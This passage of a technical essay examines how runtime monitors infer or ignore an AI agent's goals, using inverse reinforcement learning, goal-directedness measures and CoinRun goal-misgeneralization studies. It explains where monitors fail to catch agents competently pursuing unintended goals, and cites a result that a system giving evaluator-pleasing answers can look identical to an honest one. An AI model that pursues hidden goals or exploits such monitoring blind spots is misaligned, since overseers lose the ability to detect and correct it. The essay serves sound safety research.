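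Most trained policies are frozen, so they would change only if someone retrained them. Kenton and colleagues' definition therefore classifies the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, which is what a runtime monitor usually watches. They think the relevant notion of an agent for detecting goal-directed behavior is often a broader one that includes the process that created the system.

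A frozen policy may still respond to a change it can observe. If the roads to the depots swapped places, a robot that reads road signs might still find depot A. Designers could test this in a simulator by changing what the actions do, showing the policy the change, and checking whether it still acts toward the proposed goal.

### Signs of goals in the activations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a measure that is easier to compute. They imagine several ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. Another is to pick a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A third does the same with a sparse reward function, which gives almost no reward outside a few states or transitions and so should favor policies that plan ahead. They define goal-directedness as a likelihood ratio:

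G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

Sparse rewards can replace either half of the comparison. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy estimates the ratio, G. If it gives a policy a 0.9 probability of having come from a random reward, G is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each. They computed an optimal policy for half of them and gave the other half a random one. The classifier's most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. High-scoring policies did this less and kept more states within reach.

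For language models, the classifier uses activations. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on math problems in two ways, with a training signal from either one random token (a word or part of a word) per text or every token. A classifier that had learned to distinguish the two kinds of model also did so for models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems. It placed models trained on ten tokens per text in between, as expected.

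This is good evidence that the density of the training signal affects the activations. It is much less clear whether the effect has anything to do with goals. A model that learned from one token per text had a sparser training signal, but it isn't obvious why that would make it more goal-directed.

### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such measures describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

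Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples involve goals that an agent can't help or hinder. If a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, random movement is an optimal way of reaching the black hole, so the mouse might count as pursuing it. This is a weak objection to MEG, which is 0 here because no choice changes the utility. They allow that the problem may not apply to MEG, depending on how one formalizes the case.

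Their point about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The delivery robot's goal could be depot A, the nearest depot, or the depot with the shorter queue. If depot A is always the nearest and always has the shorter queue in the records, the records can't show which of these is the goal, and someone has to decide which distinctions the model will include.

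The measures also may not extend to agents that influence each other. When two mice each base their move on the other's, the simple causal model behind MEG no longer applies. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Examining a network's internals raises a different problem, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and gave their weights to a second classifier, which identified the task no better than chance. This result is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activations instead of weights. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifier's limits could explain the result.

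The best reply is that a monitor needs only the relation between a model and a system. Once designers have fixed the target variables, the environment and the comparison with chance, MEG is a definite number that anyone can recompute. They can also test on new runs whether the goal still predicts the agent's behavior. Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues both build on Dennett's view, so neither measure was meant to detect goals independently of an observer. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* defends a similar position, treating goal-directedness as a range of behaviors and arguing that knowing a system's internal structure is probably the only tractable way to predict what it will do.

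Observers may also disagree less than the critique suggests. Fernandez points out that if they judge a policy by the shortest program that predicts its behavior, their choice of programming language changes that program's length by at most a constant. The constant hardly matters when the record of behavior is long, but it could change the judgment when the record covers only ten trips by a delivery robot.

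Rajcic and Søgaard are open to such practical uses, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. That seems right, because the claim that a policy is goal-directed is incomplete until someone specifies which goals were allowed and in which situations.

### Five kinds of policy without a coherent goal

A policy can fail these tests for different reasons, the simplest being that it is random. A robot that tosses a coin at every junction has a MEG of 0 for every goal. If it turns toward A at five of ten different junctions, the method of Orseau and colleagues gives a 27% probability that it is an agent.

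A habitual policy repeats certain actions whatever they lead to, like the tic-tac-toe program with its table. It can be hard to distinguish from a goal-directed policy. Suppose a delivery robot turns left with probability 0.9 out of habit. As long as the left-hand road leads to A, it scores 0.37 for "reach A", the same as a robot whose goal is to reach A. Now suppose the two roads swap places on half of all days and the robot can see whether they have swapped. The robot with the goal switches its turn to match and still scores 0.37. The habitual robot reaches A on 90% of its trips on ordinary days and 10% on the others, which averages 50%, so its score drops to 0.

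Some policies switch between goals according to context. If a robot handles equal numbers of parcels in the morning and afternoon, and takes nine in ten morning parcels to A and nine in ten afternoon parcels to B, it scores 0 for any goal about depots alone but 0.37 for a goal that also refers to the time of day. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues point out that agents that follow instructions look fully goal-directed only if the goal may refer to the instruction. Such a policy has no single fixed goal, but it looks coherent to an observer who can see the context. When the context is hidden, Orseau and colleagues allow the agent to change goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). They still classify such a system as an agent if it switches rarely.

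A systematically biased policy has a goal but departs from it in a regular way. In a 2020 AXRP podcast interview, Shah gives the example of hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the future more than seems rational. A common formula divides a reward by 1 plus the delay, measured here in minutes. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 10 at one stop or 15 at another stop three minutes farther along the road. Ten minutes before the first stop, the rewards are worth 10/11 = 0.91 and 15/14 = 1.07, so the robot plans to go on to the second. When it reaches the first stop, they are worth 10 and 15/4 = 3.75, so it stops there instead. The maximum-entropy model accounts for random mistakes, but not for an agent that reliably abandons its plan at the same place.

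The remaining kind is a mixture of imitated agents. Suppose a robot learns by copying two drivers, one who takes 90% of parcels to A and one who takes 90% to B. If it imitates the first on a random 70% of trips and the second on the rest, it chooses A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Each driver scores 0.37, but the robot scores 0.05. Unlike with the robot that has morning and afternoon goals, an observer cannot tell from the situation which driver this robot is copying. Language models may be mixtures of this kind, since they learn from text by very many writers.

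Even a robot that copied one driver perfectly would be a borderline case. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* at first excludes agents that look goal-directed only because they are following another agent. A later reply beneath the essay withdraws the exclusion but still describes the distinction as important. The distinction matters for monitoring because if the driver starts taking parcels somewhere else, a robot that copies the driver will go there too, while one with its own goal of reaching A will still head for A.

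## What goal inference returns when the policy has no stable goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) returns a reward function whether or not the agent has a goal. A monitor that relies on this reward function works only under three conditions:

- Some reward function among those the designers allow fits the agent's normal behavior.
- The agent chooses its actions in roughly the way the method assumes.
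- Departures from normal behavior earn a low reward.

A policy without a stable goal can violate all three, sometimes without leaving any sign in the calibration data.

### Rewards that leave out what matters

Suppose the delivery robot strictly alternates between depots A and B, and its designers give the reward function a single feature, whether the trip ends at A. As with the goal-directedness measure MEG, the best model using this feature predicts the robot's next depot no better than a coin toss, so maximum-entropy IRL gives the feature a weight of 0.

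Ten normal trips then have a surprisal of 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 nats. Suppose a software fault makes the robot visit each depot twice in a row, producing the turns LLRRLLRRLL. A weight of 0 makes every sequence of ten turns equally probable, so this sequence also has a surprisal of 6.93 nats, as would ten left turns in a row. No surprisal threshold can separate the fault from normal operation, and more calibration data would only confirm the weight of 0.

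Refitting the reward on the last ten trips would detect ten left turns in a row, but not the doubled pattern. That pattern has six left turns and four right turns, so the refitted probability of A is 0.6 and the negative log-likelihood of the ten trips falls only from 6.93 to 6.73 nats.

A behavior-level monitor that predicts each turn from the last one handles this case easily. If it allows a 1% chance of repeating a turn, each change of direction costs −ln 0.99 = 0.01 nats and each repeat costs −ln 0.01 = 4.61. The monitor can't score the first trip, which has no predecessor. The other nine trips cost 0.09 nats in normal operation. The doubled pattern has five repeats and four changes, so it costs

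5 × 4.61 + 4 × 0.01 = 23.1 nats

The designers could fix the goal model by letting the reward depend on the previous depot. The model would then give the same scores as the behavior-level monitor. But the designers would have to know in advance that the previous depot matters. If the robot's normal pattern were LLRR, the reward would have to depend on the last two depots, and each additional trip included doubles the number of possible histories.

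When a policy has several goals, IRL with too simple a reward function infers an average of them. It infers a reward difference of 0 between A and B for the robot that takes nine in ten morning parcels to A and nine in ten afternoon parcels to B. The robot that copies one of two drivers at random reaches A on 66% of its trips, so IRL infers a reward difference of ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66, a mild preference for A that neither driver has.

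### Behavior that no reward function describes

Sometimes no reward will work unless memory is added to the state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current state, action and next state. They asked whether such a function can make every policy in a given acceptable set optimal and every other policy worse. One task for which this is impossible is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes these four better than all the rest.

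Another of their examples shows why. Suppose the delivery robot passes two junctions on its round and should turn left at exactly one of them. If "left, then right" is optimal, then left is a best choice at the first junction and right is a best choice at the second. If "right, then left" is optimal as well, then right is also a best choice at the first junction and left is also a best choice at the second. Both turns are then best choices at both junctions, so "left, then left" is optimal too.

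A monitor based on such a reward can't detect a violation of the rule. If the robot normally uses each acceptable route on half its rounds, the reward model gives each of the four combinations of turns a probability of one quarter, so every round has a surprisal of 1.39 nats. With a monitor that models the two turns jointly and assigns a total probability of 1% to forbidden rounds, a normal round has a surprisal of 0.70 nats and a forbidden one has 5.30.

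To test how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that could express them, and this was more common when the policies in a set differed more. This limitation of Markov rewards matters most for agents that vary their behavior between runs.

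Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Designers could run it on a list of acceptable policies before they build a goal-inference monitor, if the environment is finite and they know its transition probabilities. They would have to include every environment where the monitor will work, because a task can have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that suits them all. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for three more classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

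### Rewards that copy the policy

The designers could instead allow a separate reward for every action in every state. Then, for any policy π that gives each action a positive probability, the reward ln π(a|s) fits. This is the reward used earlier to show that fitting a reward proves nothing about goals.

To see why, consider an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which is the objective behind the maximum-entropy model. If it chooses action a with probability m(a) in state s, its average payoff from that step is

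Σ m(a) · ( r(s,a) − ln m(a) )

The term −ln m(a) is the bonus for randomness. Now set r(s,a) = ln π(a|s). The payoff becomes

Σ m(a) · ln( π(a|s) / m(a) )

This is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of m from π, which is 0 when m equals π and positive otherwise. The best possible payoff at every step is therefore 0, and the agent gets it only by following π. The agent can't gain by accepting a lower payoff now to reach a better state later, because the best payoff is 0 in every state. So π is exactly optimal for this reward, whatever process produced the policy.

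A monitor that flags low values of this reward computes −ln π(a|s), the same score as a monitor of action likelihood.

With unrestricted rewards, the lack of a goal doesn't impair detection, at least while the environment stays the same. But operators could mistake "the robot values A 2.20 more than B" for a finding about what the robot wants, when here it only restates that the robot turns left 90% of the time.

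### Why the records allow many rewards

The reward ln π(a|s) is one of infinitely many that explain the same policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the complete set is

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here λ is the weight of the randomness bonus, γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The function v gives the agent's expected future payoff from each state. It can take any value at each state, and the policy contains no information about it.

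Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are n·k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n·(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one value of v for each state.

These unknowns don't affect predictions in the original environment, but they can reverse the predictions in a new one. A reward of 2.20 for turning left and a reward of 2.20 for arriving at A fit the normal records equally well. Once the roads swap places, the first reward predicts a left turn, as the habitual robot would make, while the second predicts a right turn, as the robot that seeks A would make.

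Records from a second environment can settle whether the robot turns left out of habit or to reach A. Cao and colleagues show that if two environments differ enough in their transitions or discount, the two policies either determine the reward up to a constant or show that no single reward explains both. Suppose the robot turns left with probability 0.9 on ordinary days and 0.5 on days when the roads have swapped. Let h be the reward for turning left and d the extra reward for reaching A. Then h + d = 2.20 on ordinary days and h − d = 0 on swapped days, so both are 1.10, and the robot appears to act equally from habit and toward a goal.

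In this small example, two environments give two equations for two unknowns, so fitting a reward to the data doesn't test it. A third environment would test it, such as one where roadworks send both roads to A. Only the reward for turning left would then matter, and the model predicts a left turn with probability 0.75. A robot with no stable reward could easily turn left at a different rate.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a change of environment. On the last step, an agent's choices depend mainly on the immediate reward, because only a known final reward follows, while its earlier choices also reflect the value of later states. Under certain conditions on which states the agent can reach, these choices together determine the reward up to a constant, but only if the reward stays the same throughout the run. Cao and colleagues also warn that the calculation can magnify small estimation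 errors, so two environments that barely differ would be of little practical help.

### Goals and mistakes can explain the same behavior

So far, we have assumed that the agent chooses actions according to the maximum-entropy model. The problem becomes much worse if the observer doesn't know how the agent turns its goals into actions.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which converts a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's competence, biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy. So behavior alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

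For a robot that always goes to A, for instance, all of these explanations fit:

- It wants to reach A and plans well.
- It wants to reach B and always does the opposite of what would get it there.
- It wants nothing and turns left regardless of its reward.
- It gets a reward for whatever its policy does next and takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. A program that describes any pair fitting the policy can also compute the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that into a description of the robot that wants nothing or the robot that gets a reward for whatever it does. These empty explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest one. The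 robot that wants B and does the opposite is about as simple as the robot that wants A, since describing it takes only two extra minus signs.

They also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than the empty ones, because it has to contain detailed information about the agent's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect appeared stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planning would have to include the size of every such effect. This part of the argument is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture. All of these comparisons of length depend on using a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any explanation short.

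They conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which define what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake and don't come from the observed behavior. People presumably share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

The consequences for a monitor depend on how it scores behavior. In a familiar situation, all the explanations of the robot predict the same turns, so a score based on likelihood is the same under each, but a score based on reward differs. If the monitor used the explanation that the robot wants B but does the opposite, every normal trip would earn a low reward and a trip to B would earn a high one.

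Unlike someone watching a stranger, the designers of a trained agent know its training algorithm and whether it samples its actions or always takes the one it rates highest. This helps them model the agent's planner, but it doesn't determine what the network learned to pursue. To infer that in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues needed new levels and a judgment about what competent play looks like.

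### A wrong model of how the agent chooses

Most goal inference methods assume that the agent chooses its actions in one particular way. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors in this assumption are harmless when the observer has unlimited data.

If the method assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, no error in that assumption is harmless. With the Boltzmann model, which Ramachandran and Amir use, the inferred reward still has the correct optimal policies as long as the real agent takes the best actions more often than the others in every state, and takes every action sometimes. For the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, the model can be wrong only about how random the agent is. The same is true of the maximum-entropy model.

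Random slips therefore distort goal inference much less than systematic biases do. The robot that discounts hyperbolically plans to pass the nearer stop but reliably stops when it gets there. Because it usually acts against its earlier plan in that state, the Boltzmann model can return a reward with the wrong optimal policy.

Nearly every standard model is also sensitive to errors in the discount or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount surprising, because researchers usually choose its value somewhat arbitrarily.

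Suppose the delivery robot can collect a reward of 10 at one stop or 15 at another stop three minutes farther on, and multiplies future rewards by 0.8 for each minute of delay. The farther stop is worth 15 × 0.8³ = 7.68 when the robot decides. In the Boltzmann model with α = 1, this difference of 2.32 means the robot takes the nearer reward with probability 0.91. A monitor that knows the nearer reward but assumes a discount of 0.99 can match this probability exactly by inferring that the farther reward is 7.92 instead of 15, so the error would not show up in its calibration data.

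Then a new road cuts the extra journey to one minute. The farther stop is now worth 15 × 0.8 = 12 to the robot, so it continues there with probability 0.88. The monitor calculates the stop's value as 7.92 × 0.99 = 7.84 and assigns a probability of only 0.10 to the robot continuing. The robot's most likely choice therefore has a surprisal of 2.27 nats, compared with 0.13 under the correct discount. After a few such trips, the monitor would raise a false alarm even though the robot's goal has not changed.

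Other trained agents make choices that don't show how strong their preferences are. An ε-greedy agent usually takes its best-rated action but picks at random on a small share of steps. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such a policy reveals which action the agent rates highest, but not by how much. If the robot picks between two depots at random on 10% of its trips, it goes to the one it prefers 95% of the time. Fitting a maximum-entropy model then gives a reward difference of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, whether the robot rates the depots nearly equal or far apart. This number would poorly predict how long a detour the robot will accept.

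A later analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the distance between two rewards instead of testing whether they are equivalent. The distance is 0 when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate conclude that a very mild error in the model of how the agent chooses can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often large errors occur in practice. The review *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes slightly more encouraging experiments, in which wrong models did cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

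Even with a correct model of how the agent chooses, an inferred reward may not carry over to new environments. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models guarantees that the reward will have the right optimal policies after an arbitrary change in the transitions. Rewards often carry over better than policies, as Arora and Doshi say, but this depends on assumptions that narrow the set of possible rewards. If a policy has no goal, that set may contain no reward that fits it. Without those assumptions, every policy fits some reward, but the fit predicts little about behavior in new environments.

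### Low rewards on normal steps

Even if a reward function explains the policy perfectly, its value on a single step may mean very little. Suppose a normal run has two steps, each with a reward of −0.1. Assign a number v to every state and add v(s) − v(s′) to the reward for each step from s to s′. If v is 3 in the middle state and 0 at the start and end, the rewards become

−0.1 + 0 − 3 = −3.1

−0.1 + 3 − 0 = 2.9

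The total is still −0.2. In any run, the added numbers cancel except for v at the start and v at the end. The totals for all routes between the same two states therefore change by the same amount, and the explained policy stays the same. With discounting, the added term is v(s) − γv(s′). Researchers call this potential shaping.

A monitor that raises an alarm when the reward falls below −2 would never do so on a normal run with the original rewards, but with the altered rewards it would raise a false alarm on the first step of every normal run. It would also miss real faults. If a fault on the second step produced an original reward of −2.5, the altered reward would be 0.5, well above the threshold. Using calibration data to set the threshold would move it below −3.1 and stop the false alarms, but the monitor would still miss the fault.

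No v improves the fit, so designers can't rely on the fitting procedure to choose a sensible one. When every step has its own reward, gradient ascent leaves this part of the reward at its starting values. Two monitors could then assign the same probability to every action but raise alarms at different steps, only because they started from different random numbers.

Chance events allow another change to the rewards that leaves the policy the same. If a left turn reaches depot A 95% of the time and ends in a slide the other 5%, raising the reward for reaching A by 0.1 and lowering the reward for sliding by 1.9 leaves the average reward of a left turn unchanged. The inferred reward for a slide may therefore be very low, or high, without reflecting anything about the robot's preferences.

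The fix is to score each action by its log-probability under the model or by its advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). Here Q(s,a) is the expected future payoff after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected future payoff from s before choosing an action. Potential shaping adds the same term, v(s), to both Q and V, so it cancels. Moving reward between possible outcomes also has no effect, because Q averages over them. In the maximum-entropy model, the advantage equals λ ln π(a|s), so the two scores differ only by a constant factor.

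*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this reasoning to continuous states and actions. It proves that a change in the reward preserves the optimal behavior exactly when the change has zero advantage under the optimal policy. Scoring the advantage therefore discards only the parts of the reward that can't be inferred from the behavior.

This removes arbitrary differences between steps, but the monitor still needs a suitable set of rewards and a reasonable model of how the agent chooses. The model's log loss on the alternating robot is still 0.69 nats per trip, however the robot alternates, because the model gives both turns the same probability.

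### Allowing several goals

One reply is that designers should stop looking for a single goal. Switching IRL models, such as PRISM, described earlier, can help a lot if each goal lasts for a while.

Suppose the robot that copies two drivers now chooses one each morning and copies that driver for ten trips. On 70% of days, it chooses the driver who favors A. The table compares two models. The first has one reward and gives A a probability of 0.66 on every trip, while the second accounts for the robot copying the same driver all day. The scores are for one particular order of trips.

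| Ten trips | One reward (nats) | Two rewards (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine to A, one to B | 4.82 | 3.61 |
| One to A, nine to B | 10.12 | 4.45 |
| Five to each depot | 7.47 | 12.04 |

The first two rows show an ordinary day for each driver, and the last shows a day that is very unlikely for either. With one reward, the monitor gives the second driver's ordinary day a higher anomaly score than the last day. It ranks all three days correctly with two rewards.

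If the robot picked a driver independently before each trip, the second reward would add nothing, because the previous trip wouldn't help predict the next. If it strictly alternated between drivers, a switching model could fit its behavior with one reward for A, one for B, and a network that learns to switch after every trip. But the network would then explain all of the alternation, and the rewards would only be labels for "left" and "right". In general, a model with one reward per action and a flexible enough switching rule can reproduce any policy, which makes it effectively a behavior-level monitor.

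### Learning how an imperfect agent pursues each goal

Another approach keeps the goals but drops the assumption that the agent pursues them well. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) collects demonstrations of an agent pursuing each candidate goal and trains a separate policy to imitate each set. Given the start of a new trajectory, it compares the observed actions with those each policy would take and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error.

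The GRAIL paper gives the example of a person who walks to either a grocery store in the northeast or a workplace in the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally short, but this person always takes the one that goes north through a park. If the person sets off eastward, a method that assumes optimal behavior assigns equal probability to both destinations. GRAIL has learned that this person rarely starts a trip to the store by going east, so it predicts the workplace.

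Elhadad and colleagues built a similar test in a small grid world with two goals. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20–40% of each trajectory. GRAQL, which uses reinforcement learning to learn the value of each action for each goal, had an F1 of 0.3 to 0.5, about as good as guessing.

In another test, the agent made needless turns before each move. With six possible goals and 30% of the trajectory visible, the simplest version of GRAIL, which learns by copying the demonstrated actions, had an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for GRAQL. GRAQL assumes optimal behavior, and it did better when the agent took the shortest path without extra turns, with an F1 of 0.87 against 0.79 for GRAIL.

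The evidence is encouraging but limited. The grid-world trajectories were handmade, and in most tests GRAIL learned from seven demonstrations per goal and was tested on only three new ones. The biases were also the same in training and testing, which is the easiest case for imitation.

GRAIL chooses from a list of goals and, like other programs that do so, would need a way to flag behavior that none of those goals explains. Elhadad and colleagues leave recognizing unlisted goals to future work. Designers would also need demonstrations sorted by goal, which they can't collect from a policy that has no goal.

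The simplest version treats each "goal" as a label on a set of demonstrations and measures how well new behavior matches them, without inferring a reward. That makes it robust to odd habits, but it gives up the main advantage of a reward function, which is predicting a sensible response to a new situation. Elhadad and colleagues did not test changes in the environment's dynamics.

### Checking whether a goal improves prediction

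Designers who don't know whether their agent has a goal can fit a goal model and a goal-free model to one part of the calibration data and compare how well each predicts the rest. The measure is the average log-probability each model assigns to the withheld actions.

If the withheld data are random trips from the usual junction, the goal model and the frequency model will usually tie, because an unrestricted reward is only another way of writing the action probabilities. A better test is to withhold whole situations, such as all the trips on days with a closed road, where a goal may predict something that past frequencies can't.

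For the alternating robot, the goal model with a reward for the depot reached fits worse than the model that predicts each turn from the previous one, even on familiar trips. The goal model averages −0.69 nats per trip, and the other model averages −0.01. A handful of trips would be enough to reject the goal model.

The robot that prefers A but dislikes long detours gives the opposite result. On the day the road was closed, the goal model predicted A with probability 0.55, and the turn counter predicted A with probability 0.9. If the robot chooses A with probability 0.55, the goal model's log score averages −0.69 nats per trip and the turn counter's averages −1.09, so the goal model is better by 0.41 nats per trip.

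That difference is too small to establish from a few trips. After ten trips, it averages 4.1 nats with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the turn counter, which is the wrong model, would still score higher about one time in ten. After fifty trips, it would do so well under 1% of the time. Designers may have to create the unusual situations in a simulator or in supervised trials to get enough data.

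The goal-free model also has to be a strong one. Beating a turn counter shows little about goal inference if a goal-free model with some memory would do better still. Sheng and colleagues' comparison of PRISM with SWIRL doesn't test goal inference against a goal-free model, since both methods assume that the agent has reward functions.

If the goal model best predicts behavior in the withheld situations, designers have a good reason to use it in similar ones. But they have not shown that the agent wants what the model describes. A model in which the robot wants B but always acts against that goal would make the same predictions.

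If the two models tie, the goal-free one is the safer choice because it needs fewer assumptions. Operators should also repeat the comparison before they interpret a reward refitted after an alarm. A robot that has started turning at random and one that has started alternating would both give a reward difference of about 0. Concluding that the robot has become indifferent between the depots would not be a reliable guide to what it will do next in either case.

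## Where behavior-level monitors fail

A behavior-level monitor doesn't infer the agent's goal, so it can't get the goal wrong, but it also has little basis for telling which differences in behavior matter. As a result, it can flag an agent that is adapting sensibly and miss one that is competently doing the wrong thing.

### A sensible detour

Suppose the delivery robot works on a floor of 25 cells, arranged five by five, and normally drives straight along the middle row. The calibration data contain 1,000 visits to cells. Each cell in the middle row accounts for 199 of them, and the other five visits are in the bottom row. A simple state monitor estimates the probability of each cell from these counts, after adding one to every count so that no cell gets a probability of zero. The anomaly scores are

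−ln(200 / 1,025) = 1.63 nats for a cell in the middle row

−ln(1 / 1,025) = 6.93 nats for a cell with no visits

Then a pallet blocks the center of the floor. The robot leaves the middle row, passes through three cells it has never entered, and returns to the row on the other side. Its seven-cell route is as short as any open route, but the three new cells each score 6.93. More calibration data of the same kind would make the detour look even more unusual, because after 10,000 visits in the same proportions, an unvisited cell would score 9.21.

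A monitor with a goal model can compare the route with the best one available. The usual route takes four moves. With the center blocked, the shortest takes six, and the robot took six, so its excess is zero. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use this kind of comparison to choose training levels for agents. They define regret as

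regret = return of the best policy in this situation − return of the agent's policy

If each move reduces the total reward by one unit, regret is the number of wasted moves. The state monitor would miss the fault in a robot that shuttles between two cells of the middle row, since the robot scores 1.63 at every step. Regret reveals the fault because each round trip adds two wasted moves.

To measure regret correctly, a monitor needs an accurate map and the right criteria for scoring routes. If its map didn't include the pallet, the best route would still appear to take four moves, and the detour would count as two wasted moves. A monitor that counted only distance would also penalize the robot for going around a wet floor.

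Some behavior-level monitors also don't flag the detour. A dynamics model that has learned how the robot moves in general will predict each step correctly, and a frozen copy of the robot's network would produce the same turns. But both would give equally low anomaly scores if the same network drove the robot in circles.

The state monitor's alarm still has some value, because the floor has changed and the operators may want to move the pallet, but it isn't evidence that the robot is misbehaving.

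### The same actions toward a different goal

In CoinRun's training levels, running to the end and getting the coin took the same actions. Suppose an agent takes the action that serves its goal with probability 0.95 whenever it has a choice, and the monitor initially assigns a probability of one half to each of two goals, "get the coin" and "reach the end". Running right serves both goals in every calibration level, so the probabilities are still one half each after a thousand levels.

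Then the coin moves and the agent runs past it. The surprisal of this choice depends on which goal the monitor uses:

| Goal used by the monitor | Surprisal of passing the coin (nats) |
|---|---|
| Reach the end | 0.05 |
| Get the coin | 3.00 |
| Both, with equal probability | 0.69 |

A monitor would have a strong signal if it had settled on "get the coin" but would raise no alarm if it had settled on "reach the end". The data don't favor either goal. Averaging over the two helps only briefly. After the first missed coin, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "reach the end" to 95%, so the next missed coin has a surprisal of only 0.10 nats. A monitor that keeps updating would soon accept the wrong goal as normal.

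Behavior can also fit more than two goals. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which it could pass through that wall. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favors "move right" over "move to the wall". Yet the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. A monitor that inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behavior.

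Testing whether a policy is goal-directed also doesn't show whether it has the right goal, though it can distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of competence. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues applied the agent-or-device calculation of Orseau and colleagues to several policies. A policy that had memorized one route and got lost elsewhere had a 6.7% probability of being an agent. The probability was 99.99% both for a policy that went to the goal's old location and for one that always found the real goal.

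### Situations that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a training level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is not optimal for the intended one. They prove that when these levels are rare enough, standard training can produce a policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, this is possible whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the amount by which training may fall short of the optimum. The policy loses so little reward on the rare levels that it still counts as nearly optimal.

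Rare levels cause a similar problem for a monitor. If one run in a thousand distinguishes the two goals, a calibration set of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no such runs. The designers could create them by moving the coin in a simulator. A little variety in training also helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

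This only works if the designers think of moving the coin, and for some goals they can't create a situation that would tell them apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. On every question they can check, a system that reports its real beliefs behaves the same as one that gives whatever answer an evaluator would accept.

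Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback based only on behavior can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem concerns training, but a monitor calibrated on the same behavior lacks the same information. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest system is, and it doesn't rule out methods that also examine activations.

### What the monitors detected in CoinRun

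Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested behavior-level monitors on this failure in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They took an agent trained on levels with the coin at the end and ran it through 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever a monitor raised an alarm, a second agent, which had learned to find coins anywhere, chose the next action. A good monitor would therefore help the first agent get more coins for the same number of alarms.

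Five of the monitors measured how uncertain the agent was about its action, for example by the probability of its most likely action. All five did about equally well, and better than no help. But most of their alarms came at the far wall, after the agent had missed the coin. The agent rarely became uncertain when it encountered the coin in the middle of the level.

Trinh and colleagues then used Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region around normal data and scores new data by their distance from its center. It did barely better than the action monitors on the raw images, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better on the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, but its alarms had no apparent connection to the coin.

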